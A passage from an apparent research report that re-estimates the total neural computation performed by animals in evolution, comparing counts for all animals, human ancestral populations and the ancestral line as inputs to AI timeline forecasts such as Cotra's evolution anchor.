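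| High: Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron | 7.1 × 10^29 | 8.9 × 10^45 | 48% |

Under the low standard, the total is close to Cotra's 10^41, and nematodes account for more than three quarters of it. Counting only nematodes is least accurate under the middle standard, where it underestimates the total by about one order of magnitude. The choice of standard changes the total by almost five orders of magnitude.

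### How errors multiply

The total is a product of uncertain factors. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log(total) = log(time) + log(number of synapses) + log(FLOP/s per synapse)

An error in any factor then shifts the logarithm of the total by a fixed amount. Twice the number of synapses, for example, always adds 0.3, since 10^0.3 is about 2. If the errors are independent, some will push the total up while others push it down, and they partly cancel. Their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of squares:

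σ(total) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃²)

Here σ is a standard deviation measured in orders of magnitude. With a σ of 0.5, the true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of three of the estimate. Reasonable values for the tally are:

- **Time: 0.1.** This covers the start date and most of the doubt about when each group became numerous.
- **Number of synapses alive at once: 0.5.** The 95% bounds for small organisms in *The sizes of life* correspond to a σ of 0.5.
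- **FLOP/s per synapse: 1.5.** If Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the human brain has a 90% chance of being right, σ is 1.2. The choice between counting neurons and counting synapses adds more.

The combined error is √(0.01 + 0.25 + 2.25), or about 1.6 orders of magnitude. A normal distribution has 90% of its probability within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, so the 90% range is plus or minus 2.6 orders of magnitude. The range runs from about 8 × 10^39 to 10^45 FLOP, around a central total of 3 × 10^42.

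People often make the range too wide by multiplying all the 5th percentiles to get the low end and all the 95th percentiles to get the high end. Here that gives 1.645 × (0.1 + 0.5 + 1.5), or about 3.5 orders of magnitude either way. Three independent factors will all be at or below their 5th percentiles only once in 8,000 cases, so this range contains the true total with a probability of about 97% instead of 90%.

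Bar-On and colleagues combine errors correctly when they estimate the mass of ocean microbes that live on floating particles. The share of microbes living there and the carbon in each microbe are both uncertain by a factor of three. Their product is uncertain by a factor of about five, whereas multiplying the extremes would give nine. Rosenberg and colleagues are more cautious with land arthropods. To get a range for global biomass, they add up the lower bounds for every biome, and then the upper bounds, as if the estimates for deserts and forests were all wrong in the same direction. That would be right if one faulty sampling method had affected every biome.

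The true distribution of the total probably leans towards higher values than a symmetrical range implies. Nematodes alone perform 9 × 10^40 FLOP even under the low standard, so the total is unlikely to be far below 10^41. Using the Hodgkin–Huxley model for every neuron, however, gives a total above the top of the range.

### Why the mean is 800 times the median

If the errors in the logarithm follow a normal distribution, the total follows a log-normal one. Its mean is higher than its median because the values above the median extend much further from it than the values below. For example, if a quantity is equally likely to be 0.01, 1 or 100, its median is 1 but its mean is about 34, because an error of a factor of 100 adds 99 when it is too high and subtracts only 0.99 when it is too low.

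For a log-normal distribution with σ in orders of magnitude,

mean / median = 10^(1.15 σ²)

With σ² = 2.51, the mean is nearly 800 times the median, so a median of 3 × 10^42 FLOP gives a mean of about 2.4 × 10^45 FLOP. There is a 3% chance that the true total exceeds this mean.

The mean also depends on possibilities that nobody can estimate well. Half of it comes from totals more than half a million times the median, which have a combined probability of about 1 in 7,600. If physics or neuroscience ruled out totals above 1,000 times the median, the mean would fall from nearly 800 times the median to about 32 times, while the median would barely move because those totals hold only 3% of the probability.

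The median and other percentiles are useful for judging whether a given amount of computation is enough. For example, there is about a 63% chance that animal nervous systems have performed less than 10^43 FLOP in total. The mean is the right figure when a cost or benefit grows in proportion to the computation. A company paying a fixed price per FLOP to rerun evolution would need the mean to calculate its expected bill, and would also need to consider the upper end of the distribution carefully.

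The difference between mean and median also affects the group totals. The mean of a sum equals the sum of the means, but when the quantities are skewed, the median of the sum is usually higher than the sum of the medians. The tables above add central estimates, so they could put the median total too low. If each group's synapse count has a σ of 0.5, its mean is 1.9 times its median, and the error is less than a factor of two.

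For animal densities, an ordinary average is correct even though the data are skewed. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the number of arthropods per square metre varies by several orders of magnitude between sites, often in a roughly log-normal pattern. The densest sites hold a large share of the animals, so the median density would underestimate the population. But when several methods give different values for a single worldwide number, at most one can be right, and Bar-On and colleagues usually take the geometric mean of the values. This estimates the median if the errors are log-normal.

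### Errors that all groups share

The square-root rule requires independent errors. For two factors whose errors have a correlation ρ, the rule becomes

σ² = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

Errors of 1.5 and 0.5 combine to 1.6 if they are independent, 2.0 if they always go in the same direction, and 1.0 if they always go in opposite directions. For example, errors in the estimates of the number of fish and the size of their brains go in opposite directions.

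Errors in the population counts are mostly independent between groups, since a mistake in estimating fish numbers from trawls doesn't affect a count of soil mites, so they partly cancel when the groups are added together. If every group's number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of three, the sum is uncertain by a factor of only about two.

Every group's total uses the same figure for FLOP/s per synapse. If the right figure is 30 instead of 3, the totals for worms, flies and fish all rise tenfold, and so does their sum. Adding more kinds of animal would not reduce this error.

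For the same reason, most of the error disappears when the evolutionary total is compared with a human brain:

1. The synapse total of 3.1 × 10^42 FLOP, at 3 FLOP/s per synapse, corresponds to about 10^42 synapse-seconds.
2. A human brain has about 3 × 10^14 synapses.
3. Dividing gives 3.4 × 10^27 seconds, or about 10^20 years of one human brain's activity.

The eight billion people alive today would need about 13 billion years to match the computation performed by all the animals in evolutionary history. This estimate doesn't depend on the number of FLOP per synapse, so it is less uncertain than the total in FLOP. Its uncertainty is about a factor of ten either way, including the range of 10^14 to 10^15 for human synapses, compared with a factor of 400 for the total.

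The cancellation works only if a synapse performs the same amount of computation in every animal. If each neuron performs a fixed amount instead, the total is about 3 × 10^21 human brain-years, more than 20 times higher than with a fixed amount per synapse. If worm synapses need 1,000 updates a second and human synapses need fewer, the ratio rises about thirtyfold.

This correlation also affects Cotra's forecast, because her lifetime and evolution anchors both depend on how much computation a nervous system performs. If a synapse needs ten times as much computation as she assumed, both anchors rise tenfold and the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio is therefore easier to estimate than either anchor.

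### The measurement that would help most

Variances add, so each factor's share of the uncertainty is its σ² divided by the total of 2.51. The right-hand column shows how wide the 90% range would still be if that factor were known exactly.

| Factor | σ | Share of the variance | 90% range if known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.1 | 0.4% | ± 2.6 |
| Number of synapses | 0.5 | 10% | ± 2.5 |
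| FLOP/s per synapse | 1.5 | 90% | ± 0.8 |

Exact counts of animals and synapses would barely narrow the range. Halving the error in FLOP/s per synapse, to 0.75, would narrow it to plus or minus 1.5.

The most useful experiment would test how simple a model can be before it stops behaving like the animal. *C. elegans* is a good subject because its wiring is known and it probably has the largest effect on which group ranks first. Researchers would need to record the voltage of most of its neurons, many times a second, while the worm feeds, crawls and learns. They could then fit models with progressively slower updates and less detail in each neuron until the predictions got worse. Existing calcium recordings are too slow for this. A similar test in the fruit fly would show whether a spiking neuron needs more than a few operations per signal.

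The remaining 10% of the variance depends mostly on animals that few people have studied. A wiring map of a copepod or a springtail would replace two of the weakest guesses in the table. Better plankton surveys would also help. Ray cites a study in which nets with a 200-micrometre mesh caught only about 7% of the small plankton animals present.

Variance shares can mislead if a model treats an uncertain input as a fixed number, because that input then appears to add no uncertainty. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made this criticism of Cotra's forecast in a comment quoted by Astral Codex Ten. Her model used single values for the halving time of computing prices and for algorithmic efficiency, the input that later made the forecast inaccurate. In the tally above, the 0.5 for synapses has to cover guesses such as 1,000 synapses per fish neuron, so it may be too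 small.

### An accurate total can still be the wrong quantity

Better surveys and experiments could reduce the errors discussed so far, which concern how much computation animals performed. But even an exact total would not show whether that amount is a good guide to how much computation is needed to create intelligence. For example, Rethink Priorities notes that larger bodies tend to need more neurons for basic sensing and movement, regardless of intelligence. An exact total would include those neurons, but someone interested only in intelligence might reasonably exclude them.

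Combining the uncertainty in the tally with the uncertainty about how developers compare with natural selection makes it hard to see which one matters. Cotra kept them separate by giving the comparison its own distribution, with a spread of about five orders of magnitude. If the error is 1.6 orders of magnitude in the tally and 5 in the comparison, the combined spread is √(1.6² + 5²), or about 5.2. Eliminating every error in the tally would reduce it only to 5.0.

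## Whether to count only the ancestors of humans

The total of 3 × 10^42 FLOP includes every springtail and copepod that ever lived, and none of them were ancestors of humans. Someone who wants to know how much computation it took to produce human intelligence might therefore want a much smaller number. How much smaller depends on what "our ancestors" means. The phrase could refer to:

- the ancestral line, a single chain from parent to child with one animal per generation
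- the ancestral populations, or all members of the species from which humans descend, generation by generation
- every animal alive at the time

Cotra mixes the last two by using a count of living nematodes as a count of "our ancestors". According to Shulman and Bostrom, humans, octopuses, earthworms and nematodes all descend from a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Nematodes belong to a branch that does not lead to humans, so none of Cotra's 10^21 worms represent human ancestors. Her 10^41 FLOP is an incomplete estimate for all animals, though her wording describes the ancestral populations.

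### Estimating ancestral populations from DNA

Geneticists can estimate the size of recent ancestral populations from living people's DNA. Chance removes genetic variants faster from a small population than from a large one, so a large population keeps more variation. For variants that selection ignores,

π = 4 × N_e × μ

where π is the share of positions at which two randomly chosen copies of the genome differ, μ is the mutation rate per position per generation, and N_e is the effective population size. Two human genomes differ at about one position in 1,000, and the mutation rate is about 1.25 × 10^−8. The effective size is therefore 0.001 / (4 × 1.25 × 10^−8), or about 20,000.

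Comparing species takes the estimate further back. When Aylwyn Scally and colleagues published the gorilla genome in 2012, they found that in 30% of it the gorilla is closer to humans or chimpanzees than those two are to each other. This is surprising, because humans and chimpanzees separated more recently. It happens when different versions of the same stretch of DNA survive throughout the period between the two splits, which is more likely in a large population. The expected share of the genome is

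(2/3) × e^(−T / 2N_e)

where T is the number of generations between the splits. The exponential is the chance that the human and chimpanzee copies do not trace back to a shared copy within that period. The 2/3 is there because any two of the three species are then equally likely to have the most similar copies. If the splits were 2.5 million years apart and a generation lasted 20 years, a share of 30% implies an effective size of about 80,000 by this report's calculation.

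### Why effective sizes are too low

The effective size of a population is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variation at the same rate. In the idealised population, numbers never change and every adult has the same chance of leaving offspring. Real populations depart from these conditions in ways that nearly always make the effective size smaller than the head count.

Years when a population is small have a lasting effect because the variants lost in them do not come back. Over many generations, the effective size is the harmonic mean of the sizes in each generation, which depends mostly on the smallest ones. If a population has a million members for nine generations and 10,000 for one, its average size is about 900,000 but its effective size is only about 92,000.

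Unequal families also matter. In a population of constant size N,

N_e ≈ 4N / (V + 2)

where V is the variance in the number of offspring. If parents reproduce purely by chance, V is about 2 and the effective size equals the head count. If a few parents have most of the offspring and V is 38, the effective size is a tenth of the head count. The young, who may be most of the animals alive, add to the computation but have not yet bred.

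Richard Frankham reviewed estimates for 102 species in 1995 and found that the effective size averaged about a tenth of the number of adults when the studies allowed for all these effects. The ratio is much lower in some fish, because one female can lay millions of eggs and nearly all the young die. Lorenz Hauser and colleagues reported in 2002 that the effective size of a New Zealand snapper population was five orders of magnitude below its head count.

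Multiplying the two effective sizes above by ten gives 200,000 to 800,000 human ancestors alive at once. This report uses 400,000 for the hominins, the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees.

### Estimating older populations from body size

DNA from living people provides almost no information about the number of animals in an ancestral species 300 million years ago, but body size allows a rough estimate. If 10-gram animals have a density of 1,000 per square kilometre, Damuth's law implies a density of about 600 per square kilometre for a 20-gram mammal. If its species lived across a million square kilometres, about 600 million would be alive at once.

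In 2021, Vince Buffalo used the same combination of body size and range to estimate head counts for 172 animal species. Genetic diversity varies by only about two orders of magnitude across these species, but head counts vary by many more. Diversity is therefore a particularly poor guide to the number of very small animals.

For a worm weighing a millionth of a gram, the method gives about 2 × 10^14 individuals in one species. We can check this against living nematodes, which number about 9 × 10^20. Some biologists estimate that they belong to about a million species, which would make the average 9 × 10^14 individuals per species.

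### The totals, stage by stage

This report divides the last 600 million years into seven stages. The computation rates are the middle estimates for living animals of similar size. The primate rate is based on 2 billion neurons, a number between a marmoset's and a macaque's, at the human rate of 10^4 FLOP/s per neuron. Hominin brains grew from about 400 to 1,350 cubic centimetres, so the table uses an average hominin rate of 40% of a modern human's. The human population figure is Shulman and Bostrom's upper limit for the time before agriculture.

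For hominins, the calculation is:

1. 6.7 million years is 2.1 × 10^14 seconds.
2. One hominin at a time, at 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, performs 8.5 × 10^28 FLOP over that period.
3. A population of 400,000 performs 3.4 × 10^34 FLOP.

| Stage | Million years ago | FLOP/s each | Alive at once | FLOP, ancestral line | FLOP, ancestral populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny marine animals | 600–520 | 2 × 10^4 | 2 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^19 | 10^34 |
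| Early fish (0.3 g) | 520–370 | 3 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^10 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.0 × 10^36 |
| Early land vertebrates (100 g) | 370–225 | 3 × 10^10 | 1.8 × 10^8 | 1.4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^34 |
| Early mammals (20 g) | 225–66 | 3 × 10^11 | 6 × 10^8 | 1.5 × 10^27 | 9.0 × 10^35 |
| Primates (3 kg) | 66–7 | 2 × 10^13 | 1.4 × 10^7 | 3.7 × 10^28 | 5.2 × 10^35 |
| Hominins before *Homo sapiens* | 7–0.3 | 4 × 10^14 | 4 × 10^5 | 8.5 × 10^28 | 3.4 × 10^34 |
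| *Homo sapiens* | 0.3–0 | 10^15 | 10^7 | 9.5 × 10^27 | 9.5 × 10^34 |
| **Total** | | | | **1.3 × 10^29** | **3.6 × 10^36** |

Recent ancestors with large brains performed most of the ancestral line's computation. Hominins and humans performed 71% of it in about 1% of the time, and other primates performed almost all the rest. The whole line performed only about a hundred times as much computation as the largest AI training runs of 2026.

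In the ancestral populations, by contrast, hominins and humans account for less than 4%. Larger animals are rarer, which roughly cancels the gain in brain size. Human numbers also grew late. In *Hominid evolution*, Carter (2010) describes a few million years of rapid brain growth, followed by a much faster expansion of technology and population that began only with *Homo sapiens*.

Cotra was right that the average ancestor was tiny if every member of the ancestral populations counts equally, because more than 99.9% of them lived in the first stage. But those animals performed only 0.3% of the computation, so a tiny average ancestor is a poor basis for estimating the total.

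The total for the ancestral populations is 4.4 orders of magnitude below 10^41 and nearly six below this report's total for all animals. Estimates of an ancient species' population density and range could each easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a total thirty times higher would be only about 10^38.

A separate calculation gives a similar answer. In 2011 Camilo Mora and colleagues estimated the number of animal species at 7.8 million. Dividing the total for all animals equally among these species gives 4 × 10^35 FLOP per species, one ninth of the staged estimate. Human ancestors may well have performed more computation than average, since they have been vertebrates for most of the period.

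### Why a single line is too narrow

The ancestral line leaves out nearly all of a person's ancestors. The number of places in a family tree doubles with each generation back, reaching more than a million after 20 generations. Any route through the tree is a line of descent, and there is no biological reason to treat one route as the real one. The purely maternal line is the usual choice for tracing ancestry because mothers pass on the DNA in their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell's energy. But that DNA is only about 16,600 letters long, compared with 3 billion in the rest of the genome.

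In a sexual population, family trees also merge quickly. Joseph Chang proved this in 1999 for a simple model in which the population stays at N and every child has two randomly chosen parents. About log2(N) generations ago, somebody was an ancestor of everyone alive today. About 1.77 × log2(N) generations ago, every individual was an ancestor of either everyone alive today or no one. For 400,000 hominins, the second figure is about 33 generations, which is less than 1,000 years.

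The model also shows how many individuals become ancestors of everyone. Let q be the chance that an individual's descendants eventually die out. The average number of children is two, and the descendants die out only if every child's do, which gives

q = e^(−2(1 − q))

The solution is about 0.2, so 80% of the population become ancestors of everyone.

Real populations do not mate at random. In 2004 Douglas Rohde, Steve Olson and Chang simulated people who mostly found partners nearby and seldom moved between continents. They still found that everyone alive several thousand years ago was an ancestor of either all or none of the people living today. Even if mixing took 100 times as long in some ancestral species, it would take several hundred thousand years, which is short compared with 600 million years.

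In species whose young mostly die, far fewer than 80% of the animals alive at any moment become ancestors. The computation of the rest still belongs in the count, because natural selection works through differences between the animals that breed and those that don't, and with only one animal per generation there would be nothing to select from. The ancestral line is useful only as a lower bound, since any rerun of evolution would have to include at least one creature in each generation.

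### The case for counting only the ancestral populations

Humans had to inherit the genes that made their brains possible. Once two animal species can no longer interbreed, a genetic improvement in one almost never reaches the other. Copepods, for example, are not ancestors of humans, so none of their mutations improved the human brain, however much computation they performed.

A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines* makes this argument in terms of information, saying that when a species goes extinct without descendants, everything its evolution had accumulated is lost. The participant gives the example of the Permian (about 299 to 252 million years ago), when there were perhaps hundreds of thousands of animal species. One small burrowing animal was the ancestor of all mammals, and the innovations of the other burrowers disappeared.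 Bacteria are an exception because they can pass genes between species, but they have no brains.

This is a good reason to exclude other species from an account of where human genes came from, but a weaker reason to exclude them from an estimate of the computation it took to find those genes. A company that drills a hundred wells and finds oil in one has to pay for all hundred, even if it learned nothing from the dry ones. The ancestral populations already include many animals that left no descendants, and anyone who counts those animals but not other species needs to explain the difference.

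### The case for counting every animal

Other species might belong in the count because they were parallel attempts at evolving intelligence. Five hundred million years ago, nothing about the ancestors of humans showed that their descendants would be the ones to develop language and mathematics. If those ancestors had gone extinct, another lineage (a species and its line of descendants) might have developed them instead. The person who started the LessWrong discussion takes this view, arguing that an estimate of how much computation is enough to find an intelligent mind has to include all the computation evolution used.

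Other species also provided much of the selection on human ancestors. Predators killed the slow and the careless, prey became harder to catch, and rivals ate the same food. In discussing how detailed a simulated world would need to be, Ahuja and Schmidt considered including only what the senses of human ancestors could detect, but objected that this would leave out species that shaped human intelligence without becoming intelligent themselves.

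Their example, microorganisms, shows a weakness in using this argument to justify counting neurons. The malaria parasite has no neurons, yet it has had a large effect on human genes. A predator's brain affects its prey mainly through the predator's behaviour, which a much simpler program might imitate well enough.

Most animals also had no contact with human ancestors. For example, a nematode on the floor of the Pacific did not affect which hominins survived in Africa. Suppose that, at any time, the ancestral species interacted closely with 1,000 other species, each performing as much computation as it did. By this report's calculation, all of these species together would have performed about 4 × 10^39 FLOP. That is almost 1,000 times less than the total for all animals, so selection pressure on human ancestors is not enough to justify counting every animal.

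### If success was a lottery

The argument from parallel attempts depends on how likely each lineage was to succeed. In one extreme case, 7.8 million lineages each have the same tiny chance p of evolving human-level intelligence, and exactly one does. The natural estimate of p is then one in 7.8 million. An engineer who reruns one lineage after another should expect to need 1/p attempts. At 4 × 10^35 FLOP each, the expected cost is

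4 × 10^35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3 × 10^42 FLOP

which is the total for all animals. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, the engineer should budget for three times as many attempts. In this case, counting only the ancestral populations would be like pricing a lottery win at the cost of the winning ticket. Even the full count could be too low, since observers find themselves only where some lineage has won.

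*Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* (Erdil 2022) proposes the same correction for planets. If evolution rarely produces intelligence with a given amount of computation, the estimate for one planet should be divided by the probability of success. The AI researcher John Schulman replied that picking the best of N separate runs is much less useful than one run N times as long, because a long run can build on its earlier results.

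Schulman's point also applies to lineages. If N lineages counted only as much as one lineage with √N times the computation, 7.8 million lineages would count as about 2,800 times the computation of one, or 10^39 FLOP. The square root is only an illustration, and nobody knows the true relationship. Erdil answered that such a discount does not help if the number of planets could be arbitrarily large. That answer does not apply to species on Earth, because their number is limited.

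### If one lineage was likely to succeed

In the opposite case, the ancestors of humans had a good chance of evolving human-level intelligence from the start. Perhaps their body plan could support a large brain and each increase in intelligence helped them survive. Rerunning the ancestral populations in similar conditions would then usually produce human-level intelligence, and would take about 4 × 10^36 FLOP plus the computation needed to provide rivals and predators. The total for all animals would be nearly a million times too high, because most of it would come from animals that the rerun didn't need.

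The history of animal intelligence doesn't fit either case perfectly. Shulman and Bostrom point out that complex learning, memory and tool use evolved several times. Octopuses separated from the human line at least 560 million years ago, crows about 300 million years ago and elephants about 100 million years ago. Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to reach food without training. If these abilities required extraordinary luck, they probably wouldn't have evolved in so many separate lineages.

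Shulman and Bostrom also discuss the limits of this evidence. An octopus brain may work in a way that cannot be scaled up to human intelligence, just as the methods of a chess program do not easily transfer to other tasks. The separate lineages also inherited some of the same traits from a common ancestor. Eyes evolved in many different forms, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that this ancestor already had. Its neurons may likewise have had some rare and useful property.

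In a set of slides, Shulman lists three possible explanations for the intelligence of octopuses, crows and elephants. Each one points to a different count, and the figures below are this report's calculations:

| Explanation | What to count | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily | The ancestral populations | 4 × 10^36 |
| The step from a crow's or chimpanzee's intelligence to a human's is hard | All lineages of clever animals, for which land vertebrates are a rough substitute | 4 × 10^39 |
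| The common ancestor happened to have a brain that was easy to extend | The ancestral populations, plus a million species of tiny early animals | 10^40 |

In the last row, the luck came before the octopus and human lines separated, when all animals were small. Such a species performed about 10^34 FLOP during the first stage, so even a million failed attempts would add only 10^40 FLOP. The second row omits octopuses because the tally has no separate figure for them, and it includes many land vertebrates that are not especially clever.

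None of these explanations requires counting the nematodes, copepods and insects of the last 500 million years, which account for most of the total computation. Those animals would matter only if they had a serious chance of evolving human-level intelligence, and their small bodies make that unlikely.

### Which count to use

A safe upper limit should include all animals. The full total of 3 × 10^42 FLOP is the only one of these figures that requires no judgement about which species mattered. A cautious estimate should also allow for the uncertainty in that total, which extends to about 10^45 FLOP.

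This report's best guess at the computation behind human intelligence is about 10^38 FLOP, a thousandth of Cotra's figure. The ancestral populations account for 4 × 10^36 FLOP, and allowing for failed attempts and neighbouring species raises the total to at most about 10^40. The best guess is the midpoint of that range on a logarithmic scale. It is lower than Cotra's figure mainly because it leaves out animals that were neither ancestors of humans nor plausible alternatives.

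How much computation a rerun of evolution would need is a separate question. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the computation evolution used from what people would need to simulate it, and note that critics of the evolution anchor rarely do so. They decided against estimating the computation for a smaller world with fewer animals, because the result would no longer rest on what happened in history. That is a sound reason not to use such a figure as an anchor, but anyone rerunning evolution would still have to choose a population size.

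The ancestral populations are a better starting point for that choice than all animals, and the simulated populations could probably be smaller still. Selection can reliably favour a mutation only if its advantage is larger than about 1/(2N_e), where N_e is the effective population size, so effective size matters more than the number of individuals. A simulation that gave every creature a fair chance to breed could match the selection among 200,000 real hominins with 20,000 simulated ones. For fish-like ancestors, the reduction could be much larger.

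The choice of which animals to count also affects how much computation an engineer would save by skipping early evolution. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, suggests starting with large-brained land animals, which might save at least one or two orders of magnitude. In this report's tally, land vertebrates performed about a seven-hundredth of all animal computation, so starting with them could cut the full total by nearly three orders of magnitude. But if only human ancestors are counted, starting with the first mammals would save only a little more than half, because the earlier ancestors performed about as much computation as the later ones.

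Kokotajlo imagined developers with 10^35 FLOP available and concluded from Cotra's estimate that their rerun of evolution would have to be about a million times more efficient than the original. If only the populations of human ancestors count, it would have to be about 36 times more efficient.

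## Counting organisms, generations and genetic information instead

Natural selection is a search, and neural computation is only one way to measure its size. Mutation and sexual reproduction produce new variants, which spread or disappear as the animals that carry them live or die. Neural FLOP measures the computation used to test these variants. The number of organisms is the number of tests, the number of generations is the number of successive rounds, and genetic information is what selection kept.

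### The number of tests

Baum's guess of 10^30 to 10^40 creatures, which Shulman and Bostrom report, was part of an argument that evolution can't have found its genomes by trying every possibility. Simple arithmetic supports Baum. DNA has four bases, so there are 4^66, or about 5 × 10^39, different sequences of 66 bases. Even 10^40 creatures could not have tried every sequence much longer than that. No known DNA-based organism has a genome shorter than 150,000 base pairs, according to Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*

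The low end of Baum's range can't include microbes, because 4 to 6 × 10^30 prokaryotes are alive today. The high end is close to recent estimates that 10^39 to 10^40 cells have ever lived. Live Science's *More than duodecillion cells have existed on Earth in its history* explains the method (a duodecillion is 10^39). Researchers estimated how much organic matter plants, algae and bacteria have made since life began, then converted that amount to a number of cells using the modern ratio of production to cells.

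Each bacterium is a separate test of a genome. The cells of an animal share nearly the same genome and mostly live or die together, so for animals the number of tests is the number of individuals. This report estimates it for nematodes:

1. Nematodes have lived for a total of about 3.7 × 10^29 worm-years.
2. If the average worm lives for a month, each worm-year contains 12 lives.
3. That makes about 4 × 10^30 nematodes in all.

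An average lifespan of a week would raise the number to 2 × 10^31, and a year would lower it to 4 × 10^29. If other small animals also live for about a month, roughly 5 × 10^30 animals have ever lived, which is about the number of prokaryotes alive now. Nematodes account for nearly 90% of these animals but only 9% of the computation in this report's synapse-based estimate.

The ancestral populations of humans had far fewer members. A population of 2 × 10^14 tiny marine animals, each living a month, would produce about 2 × 10^23 lives over 80 million years. All the later ancestors add almost nothing to that total.

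### Why Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons

Shulman and Bostrom counted neurons because scoring candidates usually takes more computation than producing them, and far more when the candidates have large brains. Creating a new human genome means combining two sets of 3 billion bases, which might take 10^10 operations. Simulating the resulting brain for 30 years at 10^15 FLOP/s takes about 10^24 FLOP, a hundred trillion times as much.

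Counting organisms also gives every test equal weight, though the computation a test requires varies greatly between animals. A nematode at 2 × 10^4 FLOP/s performs about 5 × 10^10 FLOP in a month, so simulating one human life takes as much computation as simulating 20 trillion nematode lives.

In practice, the number of organisms is still a common measure of the resources used. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that breeders can measure these resources by the number of plants or animals they raise, and users of genetic algorithms by the number of candidates they score. That works when every test takes about the same resources, as it may in a breeding programme for one crop.

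### The number of rounds

*A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations in the last 500 million years, or one every five years on average. The early ancestors of humans were small and probably bred sooner than that. The table below counts generations using this report's own assumptions about generation times and compares the count with the computation of the ancestral line.

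| Stage | Years per generation | Generations | Share of generations | Share of the line's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny marine animals | 1 | 80 million | 17% | under 0.1% |
| Early fish | 1 | 150 million | 32% | 0.1% |
| Early land vertebrates | 2 | 73 million | 15% | 0.1% |
| Early mammals | 1 | 159 million | 34% | 1% |
| Primates | 5 | 12 million | 2.5% | 28% |
| Hominins and humans | 20 | 350,000 | 0.07% | 71% |

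The total is about 470 million generations. If the first marine animals bred ten times a year, it would be 1.2 billion.

Hominins, including humans, performed most of the lineage's computation in fewer than one in a thousand of its generations. Whether those generations could have added much to the brain's design depends on how much selection can achieve in a single generation.

### How fast selection can store information

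A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Specifying one of the four DNA bases takes two bits, so the 3 billion base pairs of the human genome can hold at most 6 × 10^9 bits, or 7.5 × 10^8 bytes. A random sequence of the same length has the same capacity, so this figure doesn't measure how much information selection put into the genome.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura calculated a rate for selection itself. Kimura (1960), in *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution*, related it to the substitutional load L_e, the fitness a population loses because a better version of a gene has not yet replaced a worse one:

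H = L_e / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 L_e bits per generation

In this theory, a result that would arise by chance with probability p contains −log2(p) bits. This report's simplified derivation, for organisms with one copy of each gene, shows where the formula comes from:

1. A better version starts in a fraction p of the population, with a small advantage s in growth rate.
2. When a fraction x of the population has it, that fraction grows by s × x × (1 − x) per generation. Average fitness is s × (1 − x) lower than it would be if everyone had the better version.
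3. Adding up this shortfall until the better version has taken over gives −ln(p), whatever the value of s.
4. The information gained is −log2(p), which equals −ln(p) / ln 2.

A gene version that starts in one of every 1,024 individuals adds 10 bits by replacing the others, at a total load of 6.9. Kimura estimated a load of 0.199 per generation by assuming that evolution minimizes the combined burden of harmful mutations and gene replacement. At that load, the replacement takes about 35 generations and adds 0.29 bits in each. Kimura's *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) puts the resulting total since the start of the Cambrian at about 10^8 bits.

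Worden reached a similar limit in 1995 by considering how many offspring die. If each pair of parents has n offspring and the population stays constant, two survive on average, so selection can add at most

log2(n / 2) bits per generation

Four offspring allow a gain of one bit, and sixteen allow three. Worden counts only information that shows up in an animal's body or behaviour. For example, a species gains one bit when it changes from an even mixture of blue and brown eyes to all blue.

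The real rate should be much lower than the limit, because luck also affects which animals survive. Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten steps of four bits, each step starts in one of every 16 animals and takes about 130 generations to spread to half the population. The whole organ then takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation, not counting the time needed for the right mutations to appear.

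### What sex changes

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay found a much higher limit for species that reproduce sexually. Worden describes MacKay's model to criticise it. A genome has G positions, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles in every generation, and the fitter half survives.

In a population of random genomes with G positions, the number of good positions has a standard deviation of √G / 2. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises its average by 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.4√G. Without sex, the survivors soon become copies of the best few animals, and further progress depends on new mutations. MacKay found that such a population gains up to about one bit per generation. Sex restores the variation by shuffling the parents' genes, so the population can keep gaining on the order of √G bits per generation. For Worden's figure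 of 10^8 bits in the human genome, √G is 10,000.

Worden calls the model absurd because the effects of genes do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme is missing, however good the others are, and the parts of an eye or a brain have to fit together. This is a strong objection to using MacKay's rate for a new organ, but a weaker one for traits such as body size, which depend on many genes with small effects. Hledík and colleagues note that many traits show this pattern in genetic surveys.

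Hledík and colleagues proved a more general bound that does not assume additive fitness. They define information by how much selection changes the probabilities of evolution's possible outcomes. If selection fixes n bases that would otherwise be random, it has stored 2n bits. The information stored can then increase by at most

k × N × C bits per generation

N is the population size. The factor k is 1 for asexual species and 2 for sexual species in which selection acts on both parents. C measures how unequally the animals reproduce:

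C = Σ x_g × w_g × log2(w_g)

Here x_g is the share of the population with genotype g, and w_g is that genotype's expected number of offspring divided by the average. If half the animals have no offspring and the other half have twice the average, C is 1. If one half has 10% more offspring than average and the other half has 10% fewer, C is only 0.007.

The formula includes population size because a variant can spread by chance, and weak selection only needs to improve its odds. In a population of N individuals, each with one copy of every gene, a new variant has a 1/N chance of taking over even if it is useless. A slight advantage raises that chance while adding little to C, and can store up to N bits per unit of C. Strong selection spreads the variant much faster, but most of C goes into the speed, and the yield can fall to one bit per unit. Kimura and Worden left chance out of their models,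 so they found only the stricter limit.

Hledík and colleagues give an example with roughly human numbers:

1. The effective population size is 10^4, k is 2 and C is 0.03.
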